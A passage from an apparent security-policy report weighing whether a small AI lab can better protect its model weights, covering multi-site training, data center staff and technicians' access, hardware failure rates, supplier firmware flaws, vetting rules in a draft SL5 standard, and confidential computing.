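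Nobody has publicly trained a frontier model this way. Epoch AI thinks that it is technically feasible, but that the leading companies have little reason to try it over the internet because they can afford more efficient data centers.

### What another site adds to the attack surface

With data parallelism, every site has a full copy of the weights. Splitting 32,500 chips evenly between two sites therefore creates two places where a thief could steal the whole model, each with its own guards, technicians and cleaners. If each site independently had a 5 percent chance of a leak, the chance of at least one leak would be almost 10 percent with two sites and about 19 percent with four. The 5 percent is an invented figure. Sites that share an operator also share some weaknesses, so the real increase could be smaller.

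Decoupled DiLoCo adds another copy of the shared model, held by a central program called the syncer, which merges the updates. The syncer runs on ordinary processors rather than accelerators and is split into as many pieces as there are groups of chips.

The traffic on the link is also worth stealing. The syncer sends updated pieces of the model back to each group, so anyone who could read this traffic for long enough would collect all the weights. In ordinary synchronous training, the traffic consists of gradients, which would let a thief with an early copy of the model and the training settings keep that copy up to date. Encryption should prevent both kinds of theft if it works and the machines at each end are secure.

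A fast link between sites also rules out a useful defense. Scher and Thiergart suggest capping the bandwidth out of a group of chips so that the group can send text but not training gradients. Their aim is to stop countries from secretly combining small clusters, but the cap would also slow the theft of model weights, which are as large as a gradient. A lab that trains across sites can't set the cap that low because its sites must exchange gradients.

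Orion-100B reduces the exposure at each machine by splitting the model itself into 16 stages. Each participant's chip holds only one stage, so stealing the data on one machine yields about a sixteenth of the weights. However, the run put 48 chips in five data centers, so an intruder at one of them might have found several stages. Training also ran at about 65 percent of the speed of chips sitting side by side. A lab that can fit everything in one building would give up a lot of speed for this protection.

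### Sites that serve customers

Large labs' use of many sites doesn't show that training needs them. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as a user of New Carlisle, both Colossus sites and data centers in Mississippi and New York, among others, but labs also need chips to answer customers' questions. Each group of chips doing this needs a copy of the weights but doesn't have to exchange gradients with other groups. Labs make these extra copies for commercial reasons, so a small lab with few customers can do without them.

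Reinforcement learning falls in between. Most of the work consists of the model attempting tasks, which chips at different sites can do separately as long as they receive new weights now and then, even if those weights are a few steps out of date. INTELLECT-2, a 2025 project by the company Prime Intellect, used more than 800 machines on the internet to train a model with 32 billion parameters, and it used about four times as much compute on the attempts as on updating the model. Labs therefore have a reason to use any spare chips they can find, but every site that helps with the attempts needs a copy of the weights.

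### The single-facility rule in the draft SL5 Standard

RAND's top security level, SL5, describes protection against the most capable states but doesn't give detailed rules for data centers. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) drafted such rules in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* for a nonprofit task force that consults security staff from the big labs. Their draft requires machines that can read protected weights to be inside isolated networks called Weight Enclaves, each within a single physical facility.

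A lab may have several enclaves, but no network may connect them directly. Any data too large for an enclave's outbound bandwidth limit has to travel on encrypted physical media, such as a hard drive carried by a courier. According to the draft, distributed training "may prove infeasible under this constraint".

The problem with shipping drives is the delay, not the amount of data, since 2 terabytes fit on a small drive. At five seconds per step, a site that exchanges drives once a day runs about 17,000 steps between exchanges, or 35 times the 500 tested in the DiLoCo paper. The draft suggests, as speculation, using daily deliveries for reinforcement learning. That is more plausible, because each step has to wait for the model to finish its attempts, so a day contains fewer steps.

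This rule could change, because the draft leaves open whether even several encryption devices in a row can protect a long-distance link from a leading state. If they can, the case for couriers gets weaker. The draft also allows for protected cables between buildings, so a campus might count as one facility.

The rule mainly prevents a lab from splitting a single pretraining run between distant sites. The lab can still run experiments on less sensitive models outside the enclaves, and it can train a model in one facility and then ship the finished weights to another.

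### What staying on one site costs

A lab limited to one site of a given size needs more time to train. The table assumes 16-bit arithmetic, 40 percent utilization, and a run that has the whole site to itself.

| Size of the site, in H100-equivalents | 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 117 days | 585 days | 4.8 years |
| 50,000 | 59 days | 293 days | 2.4 years |
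| 100,000 | 29 days | 146 days | 439 days |
| 300,000 | 10 days | 49 days | 146 days |

Suppose a lab has 50,000 H100-equivalents at one site and could add a second site of the same size. For a 10^26 FLOP run, the second site would save less than a month, which hardly seems worth having another copy of the weights and another staff. For a 5 × 10^26 FLOP run, it would save four to five months, depending on how much efficiency the lab loses by synchronizing the sites only rarely. Competitors could pull ahead in that time, so the lab would have to choose between speed and security.

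The lab could also avoid the choice by moving to a bigger site. With 100,000 H100-equivalents, the same run takes under five months at one site, and several companies own much larger sites. A lab that cares about security can therefore train near the frontier at a single site, and loses very little by doing so at 10^26 FLOP. For a small lab, the harder part may be finding someone willing to rent it that many chips at one site.

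## The people who can reach a training cluster

A lab of thirty people can't build, guard, cool and repair a data center alone, even if it trains at a single site. Premise 2 of the objection, that a large cluster therefore brings in many outsiders, is clearly true. The premise matters for the small-team claim only if a fair number of those outsiders have access that could lead to the weights, and if that number doesn't fall when the lab has fewer researchers.

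### What each group can do

The most basic access is to the building. Someone who can also touch a server can swap its parts or plug in a device. Someone with a privileged login can read data and change settings on many machines at once, often remotely. The most powerful access is to low-level software, such as the firmware that starts a machine before its operating system loads, because everything else on the machine depends on it.

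The table shows what each group's ordinary duties require. It is a judgment about typical jobs, and sites differ.

| Group | Enter the building | Touch a server | Log in with privileges | Change low-level software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction crews | Until handover | Rarely | No | No |
| Power and cooling engineers | Yes | Rarely, though cooling pipes run into the racks | Only to building controls | No |
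| Guards and cleaners | Yes | Not as part of the job | No | No |
| Rack technicians | Yes | Yes | Sometimes, to run tests | Sometimes, when installing updates |
| Network and storage staff | Often | Mostly switches, cables and drives | Yes, on their own equipment | Yes, on their own equipment |
| Cloud administrators | Rarely | No | Yes | Often |
| The maker's field engineers | When called | Yes | Sometimes | Yes |

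Cloud administrators can do more with the machines than a security guard on site can, even if they never enter the building. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) singles out the management plane, the systems that staff use to control the servers. These systems include a small separate computer on each server that lets staff restart or update the server remotely. An intruder who gets into the management plane may be able to spread across the whole cluster.

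Storage staff are easy to overlook. A training run regularly saves checkpoints, copies of its current state that include the weights, so that it can resume after a failure. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection AI, which released its first open-weight model that year, saved a 7.7-terabyte checkpoint every 250 steps during pretraining and 14.5 terabytes every two steps during its main reinforcement learning run. Outside partners fixed the faults in the company's shared storage.

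### Staff numbers at three sites

The firmest staffing figure comes from Microsoft (2026), which said in June that nearly 550 full-time staff worked at the first facility of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin. The company expects about 800 once a second facility opens next door. At the peak of construction, more than 3,000 builders worked there each day, according to Microsoft's *Made in Wisconsin*.

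| Site | Builders | Permanent staff |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Fairwater, Wisconsin | Nearly 10,000 over two years | Nearly 550 in June 2026 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | About 8,000 in total by June 2026 | Forecasts range from about 300 to nearly 1,700 |
| Meta El Paso, Texas | More than 4,000 at the peak | Forecast of more than 300 |

The total for builders in Abilene comes from Oracle, as reported in Chow's *Broken Bones, Lawsuits, and NDAs* (2026), which also describes a complicated web of contractors and subcontractors. Oracle (2025) promised nearly 1,700 permanent jobs there and at a nearby expansion, while Construction Owners' *Stargate AI Data Center Nears Completion in Abilene* gives about 300. Companies like to promise jobs, so Oracle's figure may be too high. The El Paso numbers come from Skinner's *How many jobs do data centers create?* (2026), which found that large data centers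 often employ between a few dozen and a few hundred people.

Fairwater's staff would outnumber a thirty-person lab by 18 to 1. If a lab of thirty and a lab of three thousand each trained at a site like Fairwater, the lab and site staff together would total about 580 and 3,550 people. The large lab would have six times as many people to worry about, although its own team is a hundred times larger.

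That comparison exaggerates what a single training run needs. Epoch AI estimates that one of the eight buildings at Abilene holds about 50,000 Blackwell chips, so eight similar buildings would hold about 400,000. A 10^26 FLOP run needs about 13,000 chips, or 3 percent of that total. The same share of the permanent staff would be 10 to 55 people, depending on which forecast is right.

But a technician whose badge opens a building may be able to reach every customer's racks in it, unless the operator locks each customer's racks separately. A small lab that rents a quarter of a building could therefore have its machines within reach of all the building's technicians.

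Builders are also sometimes still on site when training starts. In September 2025, OpenAI was already using the first building at Abilene while construction continued on the other seven, with more than 6,400 workers on the campus every day. Microsoft expects construction at Fairwater to continue next to a working data center until 2028. Fences and separate entrances can keep crews away from the finished buildings, but someone has to check thousands of workers' badges.

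### Why maintenance grows with the number of chips

Most of the repair work depends on how many parts can fail. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication between chips, cites an estimate for the links that connect servers to network switches. If each link fails on average once in five years (about 43,800 hours), a cluster with 100,000 links would have a failure every 26 minutes. In this calculation, the time between failures depends on the number of links, not the number of researchers, so it would be 81 minutes with 32,500 links and about a day with 1,800.

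The best-known example is Meta's training run for Llama 3, released in 2024. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that the run used 16,384 H100s for 54 days and had 419 unexpected interruptions, or about 8 a day. At the same rate per GPU, a run on 32,500 H100s would have about 15 a day.

Meta has since lowered its interruption rate. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs. With eight GPUs per server, that is about 9 interruptions a day. The paper attributes this partly to removing malfunctioning GPUs quickly.

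Reflection's pretraining run used 6,144 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips, a Blackwell model, and needed 103 recoveries in 20.2 days, or about 5 a day. That daily rate is roughly 70 percent higher per chip than Meta's with Llama 3, though a 10^26 run takes fewer chips of this generation. At Reflection's rate, a run on 13,000 chips would need about 11 recoveries a day.

| Run | Chips | Interruptions per day | Interruptions per 1,000 chips per day |
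|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 7.8 | 0.47 |
| Meta's later job | About 32,000 | About 9 | 0.29 |
| Beam pretraining | 6,144 | 5.1 | 0.83 |

Interruptions may increase faster than cluster size. Salpekar and colleagues also report a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs, or 80 a day. Scaling up their rate for the smaller job would give only about 29 a day. Either very large clusters have extra ways to fail, or the two figures don't count the same things. Either way, a small team that uses as many chips as a large one should expect about as many breakdowns.

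### Which faults bring someone to the machine

Hardware caused 78 percent of the interruptions in both the Llama 3 run and Meta's later job. In the Llama 3 run, GPU faults caused 30.1 percent of all interruptions, and faults in the GPUs' memory caused another 17.2 percent.

Software can handle some hardware faults without a technician by restarting a crashed program, rebooting a server, or moving the work to a spare machine. But a technician has to repair or replace a failed cable, switch or drive. If a GPU's memory fails permanently, a technician has to replace the whole unit, because the memory is part of the same package.

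The share of failures that a restart fixes varies a great deal. According to figures collected in *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from failures, restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7 percent of failures across 19 large jobs at ByteDance, but 73 percent in a separate study of 256 GPUs. At those rates, a cluster of 32,500 H100s with 15 interruptions a day would have between 4 and 12 failures a day that a restart didn't fix. This is an upper estimate of the number that need a technician, because some might need only a remote reset.

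For a second estimate, *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month at IBM, with many of the failures requiring repair by the vendor. If these rates apply to servers, a cluster of 32,500 H100s, which has about 4,060 servers, would have roughly three to seven failures a day, or between 240 and 610 over a 90-day run. Each would be an occasion for someone to open a machine, swap it out or send it away.

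Smaller clusters need far fewer visits. The 1,800 Rubin chips in the smallest frontier run would fill about 450 machines if each held four, as Reflection's do. At IBM's rates, 9 to 23 of those machines would fail each month. *SAKURAONE* (2026) reports only 21 faults in three months on a Japanese cluster for AI development. The operators cleared most of them by restarting the machine.

Automation makes repair visits less urgent but doesn't eliminate them. Of 99 recorded failures in Reflection's main reinforcement learning run, software resolved 89 without human help, but any broken machine still had to be repaired later. Reflection used only 64 of the 72 chips in each rack for its main job, partly to have spares. With enough spares, an operator can leave broken machines unrepaired for longer and send in one vetted team a week instead of a technician several times a day.

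New types of chip may require more outside experts. *SIGMA* (2025), which describes training on accelerators early in their working life, found that diagnosing problems often required specialists and manual log searches. A small lab that buys the newest chips so it can use fewer may need more help from the chipmaker's engineers.

Engineers have to inspect the model's weights to diagnose some hardware faults. At Meta, 37 interruptions came from numerical errors, including chips that silently produced wrong results. In one case, engineers noticed that 32 consecutive weights out of 2 trillion had suddenly jumped in value, and they identified the server that held them. Meta's own staff could do this, but a lab that rents its cluster would have to supply the expertise itself or let the provider's engineers see part of the model.

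### Two cases of access to customers' data

People who run computer systems have misused their access before. In 2010, Google confirmed that it had fired a site reliability engineer, one of the people who keep its services running, for breaking its privacy rules. The news site Gawker had reported that the engineer looked through teenagers' chats and call records. The engineer's job came with access to this data, so no break-in was needed.

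In the second case, the news organization ProPublica reported in 2025 that Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department. American "digital escorts" with security clearances oversaw the work, but many of them lacked the technical skill to tell whether the engineers were doing something harmful. Microsoft then said it would stop using engineers in China for this work. ProPublica had found a weakness in supervision rather than a known theft, but the weakness existed even though the Defense Department has far more influence over its suppliers than a thirty-person lab has.

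The two cases show that large, well-funded providers give some workers access that customers might not expect. Neither case involved model weights, and two cases are too few to show how common such problems are.

### Escorts, pairs and vetting in the draft SL5 Standard

The Foundation for American Innovation found that the most widely used security standards weren't written for AI training, so labs and data center operators have to improvise. The draft SL5 Standard by Thiergart and colleagues has stricter rules for the people around the machines.

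All hardware on the protected network must be in a "Red Zone", a hardened area with interlocking doors that admit one person at a time. Only people in the highest of five trust levels may enter unescorted, and two authorized people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including vendors and staff one level below the top, needs a continuous escort from the highest level, and the operator logs everything they do.

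Vetting gets stricter with each level. Everyone fills in a long background form modeled on the US government's form for security clearances. For the top two levels, investigators also interview the candidate and their references. The lab repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Two people must also approve critical operations on the weights, so a corrupt administrator can't carry them out alone.

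These rules require many trusted people. Keeping two people on duty around the clock takes at least nine people working 40-hour weeks, not counting cover for holidays and illness. Outside technicians also need escorts during repairs. A thirty-person lab would have to use almost a third of its staff for this or rely on the provider's people, whom it would have to trust as much as its own. Fewer visits would help, which is another reason to repair machines in batches.

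Escorting also has the weakness that ProPublica described. An escort who doesn't understand a firmware update can see an engineer install it but can't tell whether it was the right one. The draft partly addresses this with a separate requirement that accelerators reject firmware the manufacturer hasn't signed.

Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is good enough against the most capable states. A company can check public records and call references, but it can't search intelligence files for a candidate's links to a foreign state. They list whether labs need government help as an open question. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 directed US defense and intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies and mentioned help with vetting personnel. A lab that gets its own researchers vetted this way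 still has to consider the technicians.

### How many are left without guards, builders and cooling staff

The obvious objection to premise 2 is that most of these people never come near the weights. A plumber at Fairwater has no login and no reason to open a server. Excluding builders, guards, cleaners, and power and cooling staff removes nearly everyone in the builders' column and probably a large part of the permanent staff.

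Companies don't publish enough detail to show how large this group is. Microsoft (2025) lists the types of operations job at its Wisconsin site, from IT operations to building maintenance, but doesn't give a number for each. *Oracle hiring for Abilene, Texas, Stargate data center roles* (Data Center Dynamics) reports at least 35 openings for data center technicians. That figure covers only one employer at one moment, when the campus was still growing.

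The number of people who regularly touch the equipment in a cluster of 32,500 H100s can be estimated roughly from the repair figures. If a pair of technicians can handle three or four repairs in a shift, one or two pairs could do a day's repairs. Keeping one pair on duty around the clock takes about nine people, and keeping two pairs takes about 17. Network staff, storage staff and the manufacturer's engineers might add another ten. That makes 20 to 30 people, though the true number could easily be half or twice that. A thirty-person lab would have about as many people servicing its cluster as it has employees of its own.

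Cloud administrators add to this total, and they are the hardest to count because many work off site and don't appear in the site's staffing figures. A provider that dedicates a cluster to one customer might need only a handful, while one that runs the same management software for thousands of customers might have hundreds of engineers who could, in principle, change what runs on the lab's machines.

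It is fair to leave out guards and cleaners only if the operator keeps them away from the servers. Chamberlin (2025), in *Why Physical Security Gaps Are a Threat to AI*, claims that many organizations still use shared credentials and badges that open more doors than their holders need. Chamberlin gives no data for this claim, but the attackers at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank posed as janitors because janitors can go nearly everywhere.

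So premise 2 holds for a few dozen people with hands-on access and an unknown number of administrators, but not for the thousands in the construction figures. A few dozen people can still add a lot of risk for a small lab. By Nevo's crude calculation, if 25 outsiders could read the weights as easily as a lab's own ten researchers, the chance of a leak would rise from 18 to 51 percent. But most technicians can't read the weights that easily.

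## The suppliers of hardware and software

Someone at a hardware or software supplier, or a hacker who breaks into one, could alter a product before the lab receives it. Eclypsium, a company that sells firmware security, notes that one AI server can contain components from dozens of vendors, each with its own firmware. The software that runs on the server comes from many more vendors.

Premise 2's claim about vendors matters if every lab needs vendors to train a frontier model and a small lab needs nearly as many as a large one.

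### From the chip design to the rack

The table covers a server's path from design to installation. Its entries are judgments about typical arrangements. TSMC is the Taiwanese company that makes most AI accelerators.

| Stage | Who could alter the product | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | The chip company's engineers, and firms that sell it ready-made circuit blocks | Colleagues who test the design, since buyers never see it |
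| Fabrication and packaging | Factory staff, mostly at TSMC | The chip company's testers, if the change affects how the chip runs |
| Memory | Staff at memory makers such as SK Hynix | The same testers |
| Board and server assembly | Contract manufacturers and server companies | Inspectors who compare finished boards with the design |
| Management controllers | The controller's maker, the firm that writes its firmware, and the server company that adapts it | Security researchers who take the firmware apart |
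| Network gear | Makers of switches, network cards and cables | An operator that watches for traffic to unexpected places |
| Power and cooling | Makers of transformers, pumps and industrial controllers | Electrical inspectors, who mainly check safety |
| Delivery and installation | Shippers, installers and the makers' field engineers | Site staff who check seals, serial numbers and firmware signatures |

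Changes to the chip itself are probably the hardest to detect. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, reports that many defective chips pass factory tests. Those tests would probably miss some deliberate changes too. But a hidden circuit that leaked a model's weights without disturbing anything else would be very hard to design, and there seems to be no public case of one in an AI accelerator.

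Firmware is easier to change. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, a Gladstone AI report, Harris and Harris (2025) warn that a hacker who broke into the right network could modify the firmware that goes onto finished chips. They also report that in early 2025 almost all of TSMC's capacity for packaging AI chips (joining the processor to its memory and other parts) was in Taiwan. Labs depend on the same factories however many accelerators they buy.

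A server's management controller is a small computer that staff use to control the server remotely. It works even when the server is off, and it can change the firmware that starts the server. According to Harris and Harris, one Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes 70 percent of the world's management-controller chips. AMI, which writes controller firmware, says in a marketing page, *The $7 Trillion Control Problem*, that network cards and accelerators increasingly come with their own controllers, so a typical server has more of them than it used to.

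Power and cooling equipment poses a different risk because it never handles the model. Harris and Harris found that the overwhelming majority of transformer substations contain Chinese-made components that someone could use for sabotage. A sabotaged transformer could stop a training run, but it couldn't copy the weights. The main exception is a hidden sensor used to work out secret keys from a machine's power use. Probably only a very capable group could plant and use one.

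Hackers attack the companies that make this equipment. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (Lee, 2025) describes a 2024 ransomware attack on Bender, a German company that supplies power equipment to data centers. The hackers got into Bender's account and banking data.

Replacement parts also keep arriving after training starts, because a few hundred machines are likely to fail during a 90-day run on 32,500 H100s. Someone has to check these parts as well as the original delivery.

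### Drivers, schedulers and open-source libraries

A training program relies on several layers of other people's software. Nvidia supplies a driver, which lets the operating system control its accelerators, and CUDA, a set of tools for running calculations on them. A scheduler such as Slurm or Kubernetes assigns jobs to machines. Researchers build models from the ready-made parts in a library such as PyTorch.

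Nvidia's engineers can change the driver, and outsiders are unlikely to notice because much of the code is secret. Eclypsium describes a flaw in an Nvidia toolkit that put shared GPU machines at risk across the industry, because every major cloud provider's AI services relied on the toolkit.

Anyone can read the code of Slurm, Kubernetes and PyTorch, and many people can propose changes to it. A few maintainers decide which changes to accept, so an attacker can try to fool a maintainer, become one, or steal a maintainer's password. These projects also rely on smaller packages, called dependencies, that install automatically. Guo and Tomlinson recount that attackers targeted PyTorch through a malicious dependency in December 2022. In 2024, a criminal group called NullBulge planted malicious code on GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share code and models.

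A cybersecurity specialist told Harris and Harris that several libraries in use at leading labs had been compromised, by foreign intelligence services or by accident. Harris and Harris don't name the specialist or the libraries, so outsiders can't check the claim, but the PyTorch case makes it plausible.

Team size does matter for libraries. Three thousand researchers try out more packages than thirty do, and each new package is another chance to install something malicious. A small team is probably safer from an attack like the one on PyTorch, but it has no such advantage with the driver, the scheduler or the firmware, which the lab needs however few people use them.

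### Two flaws that reached buyers of every size

On March 11, 2025, a flaw in AMI's management-controller firmware became public. It had the maximum severity score of 10, according to Censys' *July 2 Advisory*. The UAE Cyber Security Council warned that the flaw could give attackers full control of a server, and listed ASUS, Lenovo, HPE and ASRock among the affected manufacturers. HPE and Lenovo had already released fixes.

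CISA (2025), the US cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its catalog of actively exploited flaws on June 25, 106 days after the disclosure. Censys notes that it was the first management-controller flaw in the catalog. The listing shows that some affected servers were still vulnerable months after fixes existed, but it doesn't show that anyone attacked an AI cluster.

The second flaw was in boot firmware, the code that starts a server. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI Uncovers Critical Server Firmware Bug Missed for 18 Years* that it went unnoticed for 18 years until Anthropic and Google found it. Slashdot's *Code-Execution Flaw In UEFI Firmware Threatens Most Servers On Planet Earth* (2026), which quotes the news site Ars Technica, gives its severity as 9.5 out of 10. The faulty code was in EDK II, an open-source project that virtually every supplier of boot firmware uses. Harper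 (2026) reports in *Critical UEFI Flaw Exposes Millions Of Servers To Hijacking Threat* that millions of servers were exposed.

A buyer of 1,000 machines with this firmware had the same flaw as a buyer of 100,000. Nevo's calculation about trusted employees can be adapted to show why, using the number of kinds of component as the exponent. Suppose each kind independently has a 1 percent chance of containing a flaw that a given attacker can use this year. A cluster with 40 kinds of component then has a 33 percent chance of containing at least one such flaw. The result doesn't depend on the number of machines or researchers.

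The 1 percent figure is invented. Even when a component has a flaw, an attacker who wants to steal the weights still has to reach that component and get the weights out of the building.

Random tampering with individual machines would expose large buyers more than small ones. If someone altered one server in every 10,000 at random, a buyer of 1,000 would have about a 10 percent chance of receiving an altered one, while a buyer of 100,000 would receive about ten. But an attacker who can intercept deliveries would presumably choose a customer with something worth stealing. A small order would then offer little protection, because one altered server in the right place might be enough.

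A larger fleet can also contain more kinds of components. Anthropic, for example, uses Nvidia, Google and Amazon accelerators, and each kind needs its own drivers and firmware. A small lab that buys a single model of server from one company avoids some of this variety.

Large labs probably have the advantage after a flaw becomes public. Until then, only someone skilled enough to find the flaw can use it. Once the fix is out, less skilled attackers can study it and attack anyone who hasn't installed it. Slashdot reports that updating boot firmware is slow and cumbersome because thousands of hardware makers and cloud providers each have to adapt the fix to their own products. A large lab has more machines to update but can employ people solely for that work, while a thirty-person lab may have to wait for its server company or cloud provider.

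### Who checks the suppliers

One problem is that nobody is clearly responsible for the whole machine. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), draws on interviews and other input from 21 experts in cyber and hardware security. Its list of the most urgent problems includes weaknesses for which responsibility is spread across several vendors. For example, a server company may buy its controllers from one supplier and their firmware from another, and each of the three companies may assume that another has tested the combination.

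IAPS also found that AI data centers depend on some components from China, which could tamper with parts before delivery or cut off the supply. IAPS recommends that governments map these dependencies and move production to more trusted places. It expects companies to spend too little on security if left alone, because much of the harm from a breach falls on others.

The Foundation for American Innovation compared widely used security standards with the design of a data center that trains models for a single owner. It found that buyers have little leverage because so few companies sell the accelerators, network cards and switches that AI training needs. It also found that the networks between accelerators lack the usual points for inspecting traffic, so a lab may not notice if a compromised component starts sending data where it shouldn't. This kind of comparison can show what the standards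 leave out, but not how often attackers succeed.

Gladstone AI's investigation has the most alarming findings, but its evidence is the hardest to check because Harris and Harris don't name most of the people they interviewed and blacked out parts of the published report. They interviewed more than 100 people and toured a data center with former special forces operators in November 2024. They concluded that screening hardware on arrival helps but can't stop an attacker who controls much of the supply chain, as China does. A former intelligence official told them that the only guaranteed defense is to control every step from mining the minerals to installing the parts.

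No lab can do that, whatever its size. But the official was applying the standards of a weapons program, and many of the other interviewees had worked in intelligence or the military. Their advice is most relevant to SL5, RAND's top security level, and a lab worried about criminals doesn't need its own mine.

These three investigations raise concerns about components that small and large labs both have to buy, and they support the claim that neither kind of lab can easily check them. None of the three was designed to compare small labs with large ones.

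Official rules don't yet solve this problem. Guo and Tomlinson call the supply chain for AI hardware "high-volume, concentrated, and poorly secured", but their draft covers only the computing environment and leaves the supply chain as a whole to a separate project. The draft is also voluntary for private companies, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley Rein. Wiley Rein also reports that US agencies have begun to ban some foreign-made data center equipment. Such a ban would protect small labs without requiring them to inspect anything.

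### Whether a small lab can use fewer suppliers

A small team could try to keep its cluster simple. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes an extreme version of this, with purpose-built parts that have as few features as possible and software that doesn't change. RAND thinks such a facility could be built today with proven technology, but recommends it mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because the restrictions make it unsuitable for general use.

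The design is also for inference, or running a finished model. Training is harder to simplify because researchers keep changing the code. A small lab could still freeze everything below that code, such as the driver and the firmware, and update it only for security reasons or when a new method needs it.

With the invented figures above, cutting the number of component types from 40 to 20 lowers the chance of a usable flaw from 33 to 18 percent. The lab can't cut the number to zero, because it still needs accelerators, memory, boot firmware, network gear, a driver and some way to manage the machines.

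Switching suppliers doesn't necessarily help. In August 2026, researchers at the security company runZero disclosed more than a dozen new flaws in management controllers from HPE, Supermicro, Dell, Lenovo, Huawei and others (TechRadar, *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers*). A month later, *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) described critical flaws in OpenBMC, an open-source alternative.

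The lab could also write its own replacements for public software, which would protect it from attacks on popular packages because an attacker would have to study its private code separately. But private code has fewer users to find its mistakes, and a thirty-person team has few engineers to look for them. Flaws can also survive in widely used code, as the EDK II flaw did for 18 years. Private replacements therefore seem more useful against criminals who attack many companies at once than against a state willing to study one lab.

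### What a large lab can do about its suppliers

A large company can find flaws itself and press vendors to fix them. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how its researchers analyzed widely used controller firmware from AMI. They found 18 flaws and built nine working attacks to test how serious the flaws were. AMI then patched the flaws and coordinated fixes for its other customers.

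Those customers benefited without employing any firmware researchers. The same is true of everyone who installs the fix for the flaw that Anthropic and Google found. A large lab's security work on shared components therefore also protects small labs, although the company that finds a flaw can protect its own machines first.

Even the largest companies have limited control over vendors. Anthropic and Google had arranged to keep the EDK II flaw secret until January 2027, but AMI published a description and a fix in September 2026, Slashdot reports. A small lab would normally have even less influence, unless it has some other leverage over a supplier, such as having Nvidia as a shareholder.

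Inspection is another advantage that small labs can partly share. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that develops common hardware designs, set up a program in 2023 in which approved outside reviewers audit firmware and publish their reports. In January 2026 it added security requirements for each type of device, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*. A small lab can choose products that have passed these audits, but it can't as easily pay experts to take apart a sample of its own servers and check that they match the audited design.

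The largest companies can also design their own accelerators, as Google and Amazon do, so that they no longer depend on Nvidia's designers and can leave out features they don't need. But their own chip designers become insiders, as do the partners who help turn the designs into products. Harris and Harris cite a former Google engineer who stole AI trade secrets and passed them to Chinese companies. This was theft, not sabotage, but a lab with a chip division has more employees who could do either. It also still needs an outside factory. According to Harris and Harris, TSMC made the processors for all frontier AI chips in Taiwan in 2025, including those that the labs' own suppliers had designed to compete with Nvidia's.

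## How far encryption and facility design keep people near the machines from the weights

Premise 3 of the objection, that outsiders can reach the weights, is the easiest of the four to attack, because a lab can encrypt the weights so that people who handle the machines see only scrambled data. But a chip can't do useful work on scrambled data.

Ordinary encryption protects weights while they are stored or moving, but not while a chip is calculating with them. If a lab encrypts a checkpoint and keeps the key, a thief who pulls out the drive can't read the weights on it. Encrypting network traffic protects weights from anyone who taps a cable. But a chip has to decrypt the weights in its memory before it can multiply them. Methods for calculating directly on encrypted numbers exist, but they are far too slow for training a frontier model.

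A lab can encrypt model weights in storage and in transit, but it has to decrypt them to compute with them. In a 90-day training run, the weights are therefore exposed for 90 days.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) lists the parties that can read data in use on an ordinary machine: the operating system, the hypervisor (the program that divides one physical machine among several customers), other customers and anyone with physical access. A cloud administrator who controls the hypervisor could therefore copy a model without entering the building.

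### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing tries to close this gap with protections built into the chips. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe NVIDIA's version, which also needs a suitable Intel or AMD processor. It works roughly like this:

1. **Root of trust.** The factory fuses a secret key into each GPU, which gives the chip an identity that nobody can easily fake. When the GPU starts, its hardware checks that NVIDIA signed the firmware and refuses to run anything else.
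2. **Isolated memory.** The processor sets up a confidential virtual machine, a sealed-off area for the customer's software. It encrypts this area's memory with keys that the operator's software never has. The GPU blocks outside access to its own memory.
3. **Encrypted links.** The software in the sealed area and the GPU agree on a temporary key and use it to encrypt everything they send each other.
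4. **Attestation.** The chips sign a report of their identity, firmware and settings. The customer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and the contents against a list of approved software.
5. **Release of keys.** If the report is correct, the customer sends the key that decrypts the model. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes this step for a company that runs its model on someone else's machines. Until the check succeeds, those machines hold only an encrypted file.

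The temporary keys disappear when the virtual machine shuts down or the GPU resets, so the next customer can't recover them.

The last step works differently in training. A company that serves a finished model has a valuable file from the start and can withhold the decryption key until it has checked the machine. At the start of a training run, the weights are random numbers, and they become valuable over weeks inside machines that are already running. The lab still needs attestation before it loads its code and data, and again whenever a repaired or replacement machine joins the run and loads the latest checkpoint. At Reflection's failure rate, a run on 13,000 chips would need about 11 recoveries a day, many of which could require attestation.

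Confidential computing also helps with some of the suppliers' mistakes, such as the flaw in AMI's management-controller firmware. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that a GPU in confidential mode blocks the controller's access to customer data and reports only the card's health. An attacker who took over the controller could still switch the server off, but shouldn't be able to read the model from the GPU.

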